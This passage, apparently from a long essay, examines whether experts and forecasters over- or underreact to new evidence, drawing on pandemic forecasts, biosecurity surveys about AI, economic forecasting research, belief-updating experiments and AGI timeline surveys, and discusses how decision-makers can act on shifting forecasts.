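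Laypeople overestimated an infected person's risk of dying several times over, but they expected only about one twenty-fifth as many infections as the UK had. Salience might explain the overestimate, because in April 2020 the news was full of deaths and mild cases were mostly invisible. The underestimate looks more like a failure to appreciate how fast an epidemic grows. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March 2020 whose median forecast of deaths by the end of the year was exceeded in 16 days.

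Forecasters sometimes overestimate outbreaks. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of forecasts came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred.

### Following an outbreak week by week

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a panel in the United States weekly, running 13 surveys between 18 February and 11 May 2020. The surveys show how experts revised their forecasts as data came in. In total, 41 specialists in modelling infectious disease took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week.

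At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many cases the country would have reported by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined median was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%.

The early errors are a sign of underreaction. Anyone who had noticed that the experts' forecasts were about half the true figure could have improved the next one by raising it. The experts had some excuse, because the number of reported cases depended on how quickly testing expanded as well as on the spread of the virus.

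Forecasters may have learned less than their later improvement suggests. Growth in the US slowed during the spring, which made cases easier to forecast. If cases quadruple in a week and forecasters expect them to double, the forecast is 50% too low. If cases grow by 10% and forecasters expect 5%, they have still underestimated growth, but the forecast is less than 5% too low. Larger errors in opposite directions can also cancel out to give an average error of 2.5%.

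The panel's forecast of total US deaths in 2020 moved less than might be expected. On 16 March, the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. On 30 March, after two weeks during which much of the country locked down, they gave 46%. Rising cases were a reason to expect more deaths and lockdowns a reason to expect fewer, so it could be right that the forecast barely changed. The forecasts show little sign of panic. Across five surveys, the median ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000 deaths, and 336,802 people died.

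McAndrew and Reich found that the panel's combined ranges contained the outcome for all 13 forecasts of cases and all five of deaths. The British experts' ranges had usually missed. Part of the difference is that a combined range includes the disagreements between experts. If one expert expects 50,000 to 100,000 deaths and another expects 200,000 to 400,000, a range that covers both is much wider than either. It can also be too wide to be useful. The panel's range for deaths on 16 March began at 6,000.

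Experts can also be slow to lower their forecasts as a threat recedes. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 Ebola specialists as an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was ending. Each month, after a warning about availability bias, the specialists estimated the chance that cases in particular districts would pass various thresholds. For February 2020, they gave Mabalako, which had reported 38 cases in December and 11 in January, a 60% chance of passing one of the thresholds, but it had no cases. They had also given Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, and they still rated it as high risk the next month after it had none.

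A few failed forecasts at 60% or 70% are to be expected. The specialists' combined forecast was about as accurate as two mathematical models, though the specialists overestimated the chance of small numbers of cases more than the models did. They had also mostly corrected their forecasts by March, when there were no cases anywhere and the highest chance they gave any district was 33%.

### What experts said they would think if AI passed a virology test

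In all of these studies, researchers have to infer from a revision whether the evidence justified it. Another approach is to ask people in advance how they would respond to a particular piece of evidence, then see what they do when it arrives.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% in a conditional forecast, which assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

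A person could consistently give both figures only if they thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants did think it was unlikely, and expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

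If the experts had meant what they said and learned nothing else, their estimate should then have risen fivefold, but a later survey suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a project that began in August 2025, four months after the o3 result. They asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about an outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion of damage.

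This test is imperfect because the two surveys did not follow a fixed panel and the second had a larger share of superforecasters. AI companies had also responded to the result. OpenAI said it had added protections against biological misuse to its new models, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. In the first study, experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safety limits and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

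Experts may also have decided that the test meant less than they had thought. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* points out that such tests leave out many real-world difficulties, including physical ones. That criticism is fair, but it applied equally before AI passed the test, so an expert who believed it should have given a conditional forecast well below 1.5%. It is easy to overlook a test's limitations when naming it as a warning sign if a pass still seems years away.

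The second survey also recorded some revisions as they happened. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from summer 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not significant.

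Three months after their first answers, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and estimated the risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This roughly matches their answers to hypothetical questions, where the median was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if half did. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which could account for some of the change.

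The forecasters' stated and actual revisions matched better for the trial than for the virology test, though the trial's result called for very little revision. The models in the trial are now well out of date, and a repeat with newer ones would be a harder test. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did.

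## Economic forecasters and experiments: where overreaction can be measured

Pandemics are too rare to show whether experts usually revise their forecasts too far. Economists forecast inflation, growth and interest rates every quarter, and most of these forecasts come due within about a year. Decades of surveys have collected thousands of forecasts whose errors are now known, so researchers can check whether the errors follow a pattern.

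### When a revision predicts the error

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether forecasters' latest revision predicts how wrong they will be. The revision is the new forecast minus the old forecast of the same quantity. The error is the outcome minus the new forecast. The test fits a straight line through many pairs of the two:

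error = a + b × revision

Suppose forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If inflation tends to be above 3% after such revisions, they should have raised the forecast further. The slope b is then positive, which means underreaction. If inflation tends to be below 3%, they raised it too far, and b is negative, which means overreaction. For a rational forecaster with all the available information, b is zero, because they know their own revision when they make the forecast and would already have corrected any error they could predict from it.

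Unlike the excess-movement test, this one can detect overreaction in forecasts of quantities, because it uses the outcomes.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied their test to the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For inflation about a year ahead, the slope was 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically came in 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the average forecast had moved only about 45% as far as it should have (1/2.2). Across 13 economic variables, the average slope was about 0.7.

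The average forecast can lag behind the news even when every forecaster uses their own information correctly, because each may see only part of the news or see it late. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore did not conclude that forecasters are irrational. To find out whether individuals make mistakes, researchers have to test individual forecasts.

### Individuals overreact while their average underreacts

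In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on individual forecasters. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2016 and Blue Chip, a survey of major financial institutions. Each survey has about 40 forecasters at a time, and the two together gave 22 series of forecasts, all for about a year ahead.

| Forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
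|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year Treasury interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, while the slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14. An individual slope of −0.22 means that when a forecaster raised their GDP forecast by one point, about a fifth of the increase was excessive. Individuals underreacted, however, when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates, and their slope for inflation was not statistically different from zero.

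Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts. In a small example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, start by expecting 2% inflation. Two unrelated pieces of news are coming, each equally likely to add one point to inflation or subtract one. Anna sees only the first piece, and Ben sees only the second. Each should move their forecast by one point, but both move it by 1.5.

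| Anna's news | Ben's news | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Average forecast | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4% |
| +1 | −1 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Anna forecasts 3.5% in the first two rows, where inflation averages 3%, so she overreacts. The average forecast reaches 3.5% only in the first row, where inflation is 4%, so the average underreacts. The slope is −1/3 for each person and +1/3 for their average. Anna reacts too much to her own news and not at all to Ben's, and in the average forecast the missing reaction outweighs the overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues estimated that real forecasters overreact by roughly 50%, as Anna does in this example.

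If Anna and Ben both saw the first piece of news and neither saw the second, both would say 3.5% when inflation averages 3%, and their average would overreact as much as each of them does. The argument that averages underreact is therefore weakest for an event that everyone hears about, such as the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters in the economic surveys usually moved less uniformly than Anna and Ben would in this case. In 78% of quarters, fewer than four in five moved their inflation forecast in the same direction. Averages do sometimes overreact, however. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier work on forecasts of companies' long-term earnings growth, where a rise in the average forecast tends to precede disappointment.

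Careless answers could also produce a negative slope. Someone who types 3.5% instead of 2.5% adds a point to their revision and subtracts a point from their error (the outcome minus the forecast), which looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues therefore used revisions of the forecast for one quarter to predict errors in the forecast for another, and still found that individuals overreacted. This method accounts for typing mistakes, but not for random shifts in a person's whole outlook from one survey to the next.

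Another possibility is that forecasters exaggerate in public to stand out from their rivals. That would matter more in Blue Chip, which names its forecasters, than in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps them anonymous. But on the variables in both surveys, the named forecasters did not overreact noticeably more.

### Recession forecasts in April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Wall Street Journal surveyed 64 economists from 4 to 8 April, and their average probability of a US recession within twelve months was 45%, up from 22% in January (Asia Business Daily, *Trump Tariff Boomerang... US Recession Probability Rises from 22% to 45%*). By July, the average had fallen about halfway back to its January level (InvestmentNews, *Is tariff impact on inflation, recession risk overplayed?*, 2025).

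| Wall Street Journal survey | Chance of a recession within twelve months | Forecast growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 22% | 2% |
| April 2025 | 45% | 0.8% |
| July 2025 | 33% | 1% |

Going from 22% to 45% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, but not all of that evidence had to come from the announcement. In the CNBC Fed Survey of fund managers, strategists and analysts, the chance of a recession had already risen from 23% in January to 36% in March, according to NBC New York's *Slower economic growth is likely ahead with risk of a recession rising* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Economists Say Trade War Makes US Recession Almost a Coin Flip* (2025) reported that economists in Bloomberg's monthly survey went from 30% in March to 45% in late April, which takes a ratio of only 1.9.

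The economists had all heard the same announcement, but their individual answers in the April survey ranged from 1% to 99% (EconomicGreenfield, 2025). They mostly disagreed about how much harm tariffs would do and how long the tariffs would last, unlike Anna and Ben in the earlier example, who disagree because they have seen different news.

The fall to 33% could mean that forecasters overreacted in April, but the policy had also changed. On 9 April, the day after the survey closed, Trump paused many of the new tariffs for 90 days. Even after the pause, a Reuters (2025) poll on 14–17 April found that the median probability of a recession was still approaching 50%, because the trade war with China was escalating. By July, however, *Economists Somewhat Less Concerned in Latest WSJ Survey* (Gastaldo, 2025) reported that Trump had "cooled a bit" on his threats.

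A change of policy could explain the whole fall, even if no economist changed their mind about how much harm tariffs do. Suppose economists thought a recession was 50% likely if the April tariffs stayed and 30% likely if Trump backed down. If they gave the tariffs a 75% chance of staying, their forecast in April would be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45%. If by July they gave the April tariffs only a 15% chance of returning, their forecast would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%.

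There was no recession in 2025. That is only weak evidence against the April forecast, because a year without a recession is 1.4 times as likely under a 22% forecast as under a 45% forecast (0.78/0.55). Each survey also asked about the next twelve months, so the three probabilities refer to different periods.

The growth forecasts are easier to judge because all three were for the same year. The economists cut their forecast by 1.2 points in April and restored only 0.2 points in July. The economy then grew by about 2% over 2025, as they had expected in January. In hindsight, the whole April cut was a mistake, and it would count as overreaction under the error-on-revision test. But the economists were forecasting under tariffs that Trump later reduced, and one year is only one data point.

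Even a long record can mislead when policy changes abruptly. The title of a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, indicates that rational, fully informed forecasters can make predictable errors if the economy switches between regimes. If economists correctly give a policy a 75% chance of lasting and the president drops it, most of their errors that year will be in the same direction.

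A better survey would have measured forecasters' estimates of the chance of a recession if the April tariffs stayed in force for a year. If those estimates had also fallen by July without any new economic data, overreaction in April would be the more likely explanation.

### Weak and strong evidence

In an experiment, researchers can calculate exactly how far people should revise their estimates. Augenblick and colleagues, whose finding about weak and strong evidence came up at the start, showed 500 people a card drawn from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades. Participants knew the proportions and estimated how likely the card was to have come from each deck. The researchers varied the proportions so that the card provided almost no evidence in some rounds and was nearly conclusive in others.

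Almost everyone revised in the right direction, but people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as only about two-thirds of their actual strength. Strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so treating a card as twice as strong means squaring its ratio. People overreacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than about 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.8) and underreacted to stronger cards.

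The two mistakes differ greatly in percentage points. According to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, people who saw a card that is right 55% of the time moved from 50% to between 56% and 57%, which is one to two points too far. Those who saw a card that is right 95% of the time moved only to 88%, seven points short. One piece of weak evidence therefore causes only a small error, but someone who follows the news every day receives many such pieces.

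Augenblick and colleagues think people know which way to revise but have only a rough idea of how far, so they tend to revise by a moderate amount. Consistent with this, the effect was larger among people who had done fewer rounds and those who felt less sure of their answers. The pattern also appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each basket. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which reveal little about the result, and underreacted to those in the fourth.

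Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a task closer to noticing that a technology has entered a new phase. They told 40 people at the University of Chicago that a computer would draw balls from a mostly red urn and might switch at any point to a mostly blue one. The chance of a switch before each draw was between 2% and 20%, depending on the trial. A blue ball was between 1.5 and 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. Participants knew these figures. After each of ten draws, they estimated the probability that a switch had happened.

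Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the figures. Massey and Wu's fitted model implies that they treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1, and a ratio of 9 as about 5.5. When switches were rarest, participants also acted as if a switch were about 1.7 times as likely as it really was, and when switches were most common, they acted as if it were half as likely. People are therefore most prone to overreact when real change is rare and the evidence is noisy, and to underreact when change is common and the evidence is clear.

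This finding concerns relative tendencies, and people in the experiment underreacted overall. After a blue ball, they typically raised their probability by about 8 points when they should have raised it by 16, and they moved too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings.

Neither experiment gives a rule that always holds. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction in complex settings, where they propose that people simplify the problem by attending to whatever is most salient. Forecasting AI or pandemics is much more complicated than making judgments about a deck of cards.

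### Forecasters who move in small steps

Better forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and had 481 questions about world events. Half the questions were open for less than 81 days. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points with each revision, while superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points.

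Atanasov and colleagues measured how each person revised their forecasts on half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half. They scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (always certain and wrong), and a person who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| How forecasters revised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small steps, often | 0.292 |
| Large steps, often | 0.374 |
| Small steps, rarely | 0.394 |
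| Large steps, rarely | 0.432 |

The same data suggest that forecasters should not make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, and the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts very slightly. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions.

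Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Poor first forecasts also help explain why most forecasters' probabilities moved more than the excess-movement test allows, even though their revisions were slightly too small. Someone who starts at 90% for no good reason and works down to 20% has moved a lot, even if the evidence justified a still lower probability.

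Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of training that covered base rates and how to combine sources. The training did not tell them to make small revisions, but it made their revisions 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. The researchers estimate that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy.

Most of these questions concerned events that developed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where evidence arrives in a few large pieces, as in clinical trials. The superforecasters who moved from 5% to 98% on COVID-19 vaccines were following that kind of evidence.

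### Central bankers and the inflation they lived through

Salience normally fades, so the revisions it causes should tend to reverse. But a memorable experience can affect an expert's forecasts for decades. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2020), Malmendier, Nagel and Yan studied the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Its members see the same data and staff forecasts but differ in age. Inflation averaged 3.8% during the adult life of Charles Plosser, who retired from the committee around 2014, and 2.5% during that of his younger colleague Narayana Kocherlakota.

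Malmendier and colleagues calculated the inflation forecast each member would make based only on inflation during their own lifetime, with more weight on recent years. They compared it with the forecasts members had submitted since 1992. Members gave their own experience a weight of at least 37%.

Experience also predicted how members voted between 1951 and 2014. A member whose experience-based forecast was one standard deviation higher than was typical at that meeting was about a third more likely to dissent in favour of higher interest rates and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of lower ones. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that without this influence, the committee would have set rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower in the 2000s.

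The economy changes, which is a sensible reason to give old data less weight, but that reason applies equally to all committee members, so it can't explain why older and younger members disagree. They may instead disagree because members who lived through high inflation dislike it more. Malmendier and colleagues reply that a dislike of inflation would not easily explain why those members also forecast more of it. They also cite earlier work showing that the committee's forecasts became less accurate when they departed from its staff's forecasts.

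This weakens one way of telling salience from evidence. If a forecast moves after a striking event and doesn't move back, the event may have been good evidence, or it may still be vivid to the people who lived through it. Comparing experts of different ages would help separate the two, since all of them can read about the event but only some experienced it.

### Questions that resolve in decades

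Nobody can yet calculate the error in a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The nearest substitute is to check whether each revision of the forecast predicts the next one. If people overreact, a rise in their probability should predict a later fall. The test requires the same people to keep forecasting the same event by the same date. If successive revisions had a correlation of −0.3, detecting it would take at least 40 independent revisions. A yearly survey would take four decades to collect that many, and adding respondents would help little because they all react to the same news.

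Bastianello and Imas (2025) report in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that, in surveys of economic and financial forecasts, people overreact more at longer horizons and underreact more at shorter ones. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the final two weeks. If the pattern holds at much longer horizons, people making forecasts about 2047 should overreact a great deal.

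However, the "long" horizons in this research are mostly months or a few years, and forecasters in the surveys underreact more when changes tend to last. An AI system's ability to write code will last, unlike a jump in house building, which may disappear the next quarter. Forecasts of AI therefore combine a long horizon, which favours overreaction, with lasting change, which favours underreaction. No study of economic forecasts shows which effect is stronger over 25 years.

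People who forecast HLMI also lack regular feedback on their errors. Economic forecasters see theirs every few months, and practice reduced mistakes in both the card and the urn experiments. Without such practice, HLMI forecasters may be more likely to revise too much or too little for the strength of the evidence.

AI researchers were too slow to expect progress on narrow tasks, but the card experiments suggest that they may not also underreact about HLMI. A new model's test score is strong evidence about next year's scores and much weaker evidence about 2047. Someone who revises both forecasts moderately could move the first too little and the second too much.

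## What decision-makers can do with a forecast that keeps moving

Nobody will know for decades whether forecasters overreacted about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but governments and companies have to decide now whether to prepare for it. Many of those decisions would be the same under a wide range of forecasts.

### When the number matters

Suppose a preparation costs 10 and saves 100 if the event happens within ten years. If the probability of that is p, the expected saving is 100p, so preparing is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%.

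If the chance of HLMI is the same each year, the median dates in the 2022 survey of AI researchers imply about a 17% chance of HLMI within ten years, and those in the 2023 survey imply about 25%. This change raises the expected net gain from preparing from 7 to 15, but preparing is worthwhile under either forecast. A move from 5% to 70% would change the decision, because preparing would go from an expected loss of 5 to an expected gain of 60.

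The choice of question can matter more than the year of the survey. In 2023, the researchers' answers implied only about a 7% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years. A government would prepare if it read the HLMI forecast but not if it read this one.

The threshold is the cost divided by the saving, so it differs between preparations. If this one saved only 50, the threshold would be 20%, and the move from 17% to 25% would change the decision.

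Small forecast errors near the threshold make little difference to the expected outcome. If the true chance is 12% and a government doesn't prepare because the forecast is 8%, it gives up an expected gain of only 2. A forecast that moves between 8% and 12% does little harm unless the government keeps starting and cancelling the preparation.

### Committing in stages

Suppose the forecast is 12% and better evidence will arrive within a year. That evidence has a 20% chance of raising the forecast to 40% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%, which average to 12%. For simplicity, assume the event can't happen during that year.

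If the government could cancel for a full refund, it could commit now and pull out if the forecast fell, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6. If it can't recover any of the 10, the expected gain from committing now is only 2. It could wait, but suppose a late start would save only half as much. Or it could spend 2 now on the slowest part of the work and the other 8 only if the forecast rises.

| Plan | Net gain if the forecast rises to 40% | Net gain if it falls to 5% | Average |
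|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all 10 now | 30 | −5 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then spend 10 if the forecast rises | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Spend 2 now, then 8 if the forecast rises | 30 | −2 | 4.4 |

The staged plan does best because it keeps the full saving and reduces the cost of reversing course from 10 to 2. It has no advantage if the government would finish the work however the forecast changed.

The staged plan also depends on the later forecast containing real information. Suppose the true chance stays at 12%, and the forecast moves to 40% or 5% only because someone reworded the question. The plan then loses 1.2 on average, because the government usually abandons a worthwhile preparation. Committing at the start would still gain 2.

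Economists call the right to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to a company that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait for better models. Waiting lets the company see how good AI becomes, while a pilot is worth its cost only if it improves what the company can do when it decides. The paper also cites a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. The company must have a credible right to go ahead, a limit on its losses and a real choice to make later, so a pilot that no manager would dare to cancel does not qualify.

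### Buying vaccines before the trials finished

The US government made commitments of this kind between March and November 2020, when it awarded six companies contracts to develop COVID-19 vaccines and supply an initial 600 million doses. *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the contracts' estimated worth at $12.8 billion. The six vaccines used three technologies, so one scientific failure was less likely to stop all six. GAO also found that companies started large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running.

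The contracts limited how much the government could lose. Under Pfizer's, signed in July, the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only as doses arrived and after regulators had cleared the vaccine. Moderna got money earlier, as it met milestones, but the government could end the contract if the vaccine failed to win authorisation. That contract covered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with options to buy up to 400 million more at $16.50. The government bought 100 million of the extra doses in December 2020 and another 100 million in February 2021.

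Paying early also gave the government information. The five companies whose development work the government funded agreed to let officials into their factories. Officials told GAO that they had less insight into Pfizer's work, which the government had not funded.

The superforecasters' low forecasts in early summer were no reason to withhold the money. Suppose the whole $12.8 billion had been at risk and had only a 5% chance of bringing vaccines forward. The spending would still have broken even as long as earlier vaccines were worth at least $256 billion, a little over 1% of what the US economy produces in a year.

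The vaccine forecast also depended on whether officials kept funding the contracts, so an official who cancelled them because of a low forecast would have made success even less likely. To decide whether to spend the money, officials needed two forecasts, one assuming they spent it and one assuming they did not.

### How much of a revision to believe

When a decision does depend on the number, a revision can deserve more weight than its size suggests, or less.

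If an aggregate forecast updates slowly, one revision is a reason to expect another in the same direction. Based on past errors, someone who saw the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rise from 2% to 3% should have planned for inflation of about 4.2%. An estimate this precise requires a long record of similar forecasts with known outcomes, which HLMI forecasts lack. But AI researchers have been slow to revise their forecasts of narrow tasks, and the Metaculus median can lag because it includes old forecasts. In both cases, a further move in the same direction is more likely than a reversal, although nobody can say how large it will be.

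A forecast from one person may need the opposite correction. Individual economists tend to overshoot when they revise their GDP forecasts, so someone who has only one economist's forecast should treat a one-point rise in the forecast as about 0.8 of a point.

Users should also give a revision less weight if the event that prompted it is weak evidence about the outcome. They can check this by calculating the likelihood ratio that the revision implies, which is about 3.9 for a move from 10% to 30%. A user who thinks the event justified a ratio of only 2 should stop at 18%. This check assumes the starting forecast was sensible, which it probably wasn't in the P versus NP market.

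If two surveys worded their questions differently, a change smaller than the usual effect of wording isn't evidence that opinion moved. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the dates by which five groups gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving. They range from 2026 for AI company leaders to 2047 for superforecasters. But the groups used several definitions of AGI and answered at different times between 2022 and 2025, so the list can't show how far expert opinion moved.

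Even a fairly small change in a forecast can be real if the question's wording stays the same, as the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date was. The probability itself remains uncertain, because the two answer formats in the 2023 survey imply an 18% and a 33% chance of HLMI within ten years. Which estimate is right matters to someone who would act at a 25% chance, but not to someone who would act at 10%, since both estimates are above that.

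### Surveys that make changes easier to read

Some survey practices help users find out why a forecast moved. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people again, while AI Impacts keeps its wording and assigns people randomly to different answer formats. The results are good evidence that these practices reveal things a single average would hide, but not that users make better decisions as a result. The practices also have drawbacks. People drop out of panels, and those who stay may become less typical of their profession. An unchanged question can become a poor measure of what users care about, like the Metaculus question that still requires an AI to assemble a model car.

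Decision-makers can check forecasts of near-term indicators within a year or two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which experts expected AI to solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, the best model had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, so AI had almost certainly reached the level forecast for 2030 several years early.

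The same report noted that AI could complete 30-minute software tasks with 80% success and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, reaching three hours would take another 18 months. In May 2026, three months after the report came out, METR measured just over three hours. The 30-minute figure was already some months old when the report came out, but progress had still been much faster than the trend. A government tracking this indicator would have had a reason to revise its plans without waiting for a new AGI survey.

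Conditional forecasts made before an event give users something to compare later forecasts with. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate, apparently the superforecasters', rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If AI reaches that level and the superforecasters still say 8%, users can ask why their forecast did not rise to 18%. People do not always follow their own conditional forecasts, as the biosecurity experts showed after AI passed the virology test.

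Conditional forecasts can also show whether a date is worth arguing about. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, describes a survey of economists, AI researchers and others about US productivity. The economists' median forecast was growth of 1.2% a year to 2030, or about 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people assuming the same speed of AI progress, so most of it would remain even if everyone agreed on when AGI would arrive.

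When forecasters publish their reasons, users can check whether a forecast started from the wrong comparison. Dattani argued in UnHerd that readers should examine how superforecasters had reached their vaccine forecasts instead of just taking the average. A reader who saw that a forecast relied on how long vaccines take in normal times could have asked which of the usual delays still applied. Users can also see from the reasons when several forecasters are relying on the same report, which they can't tell from an average.

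Publishing the whole distribution instead of the median would be the most useful change for many users. Someone who would prepare if HLMI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years needs to know the date by which it has a 10% chance. That date was less than ten years away in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the preparation in the earlier example was worthwhile every time, even when the median was more than 35 years away.

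### What official assessments do about dates

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives no date for AGI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report found "little expert consensus" on the path of AI progress, so it presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
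|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report treats all four scenarios as plausible but gives none of them a probability. This avoids false precision, and a government can still use the list to look for measures that help in every scenario. It can't use the list to decide whether to adopt a measure that helps only if progress accelerates, because that decision depends on whether the chance of acceleration is 2% or 40%.

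Scenarios can still become less plausible as evidence arrives. In the first scenario, progress halts soon after 2025. AI kept improving quickly through 2026, so a plateau would now have to begin later and at a higher level.

Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers not to underestimate new capabilities or overreact to technical advances that may have little practical effect. They recommend planning for several scenarios and tracking indicators such as performance on real-world tasks.

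The UN panel also avoids dates, labelling developments only as short-term, medium-term or long-term. Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may be too late to act on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel has cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow 2.7 to 5.7 times in the ten months between the preliminary report and the annual one. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs in the meantime, which governments will need if they want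 to follow changes this fast.

### Whether to prepare for an early date

When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He argued that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises treating the move towards earlier AGI dates as a real signal, because several forecasting methods show it. It also warns that some preparations may not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right.

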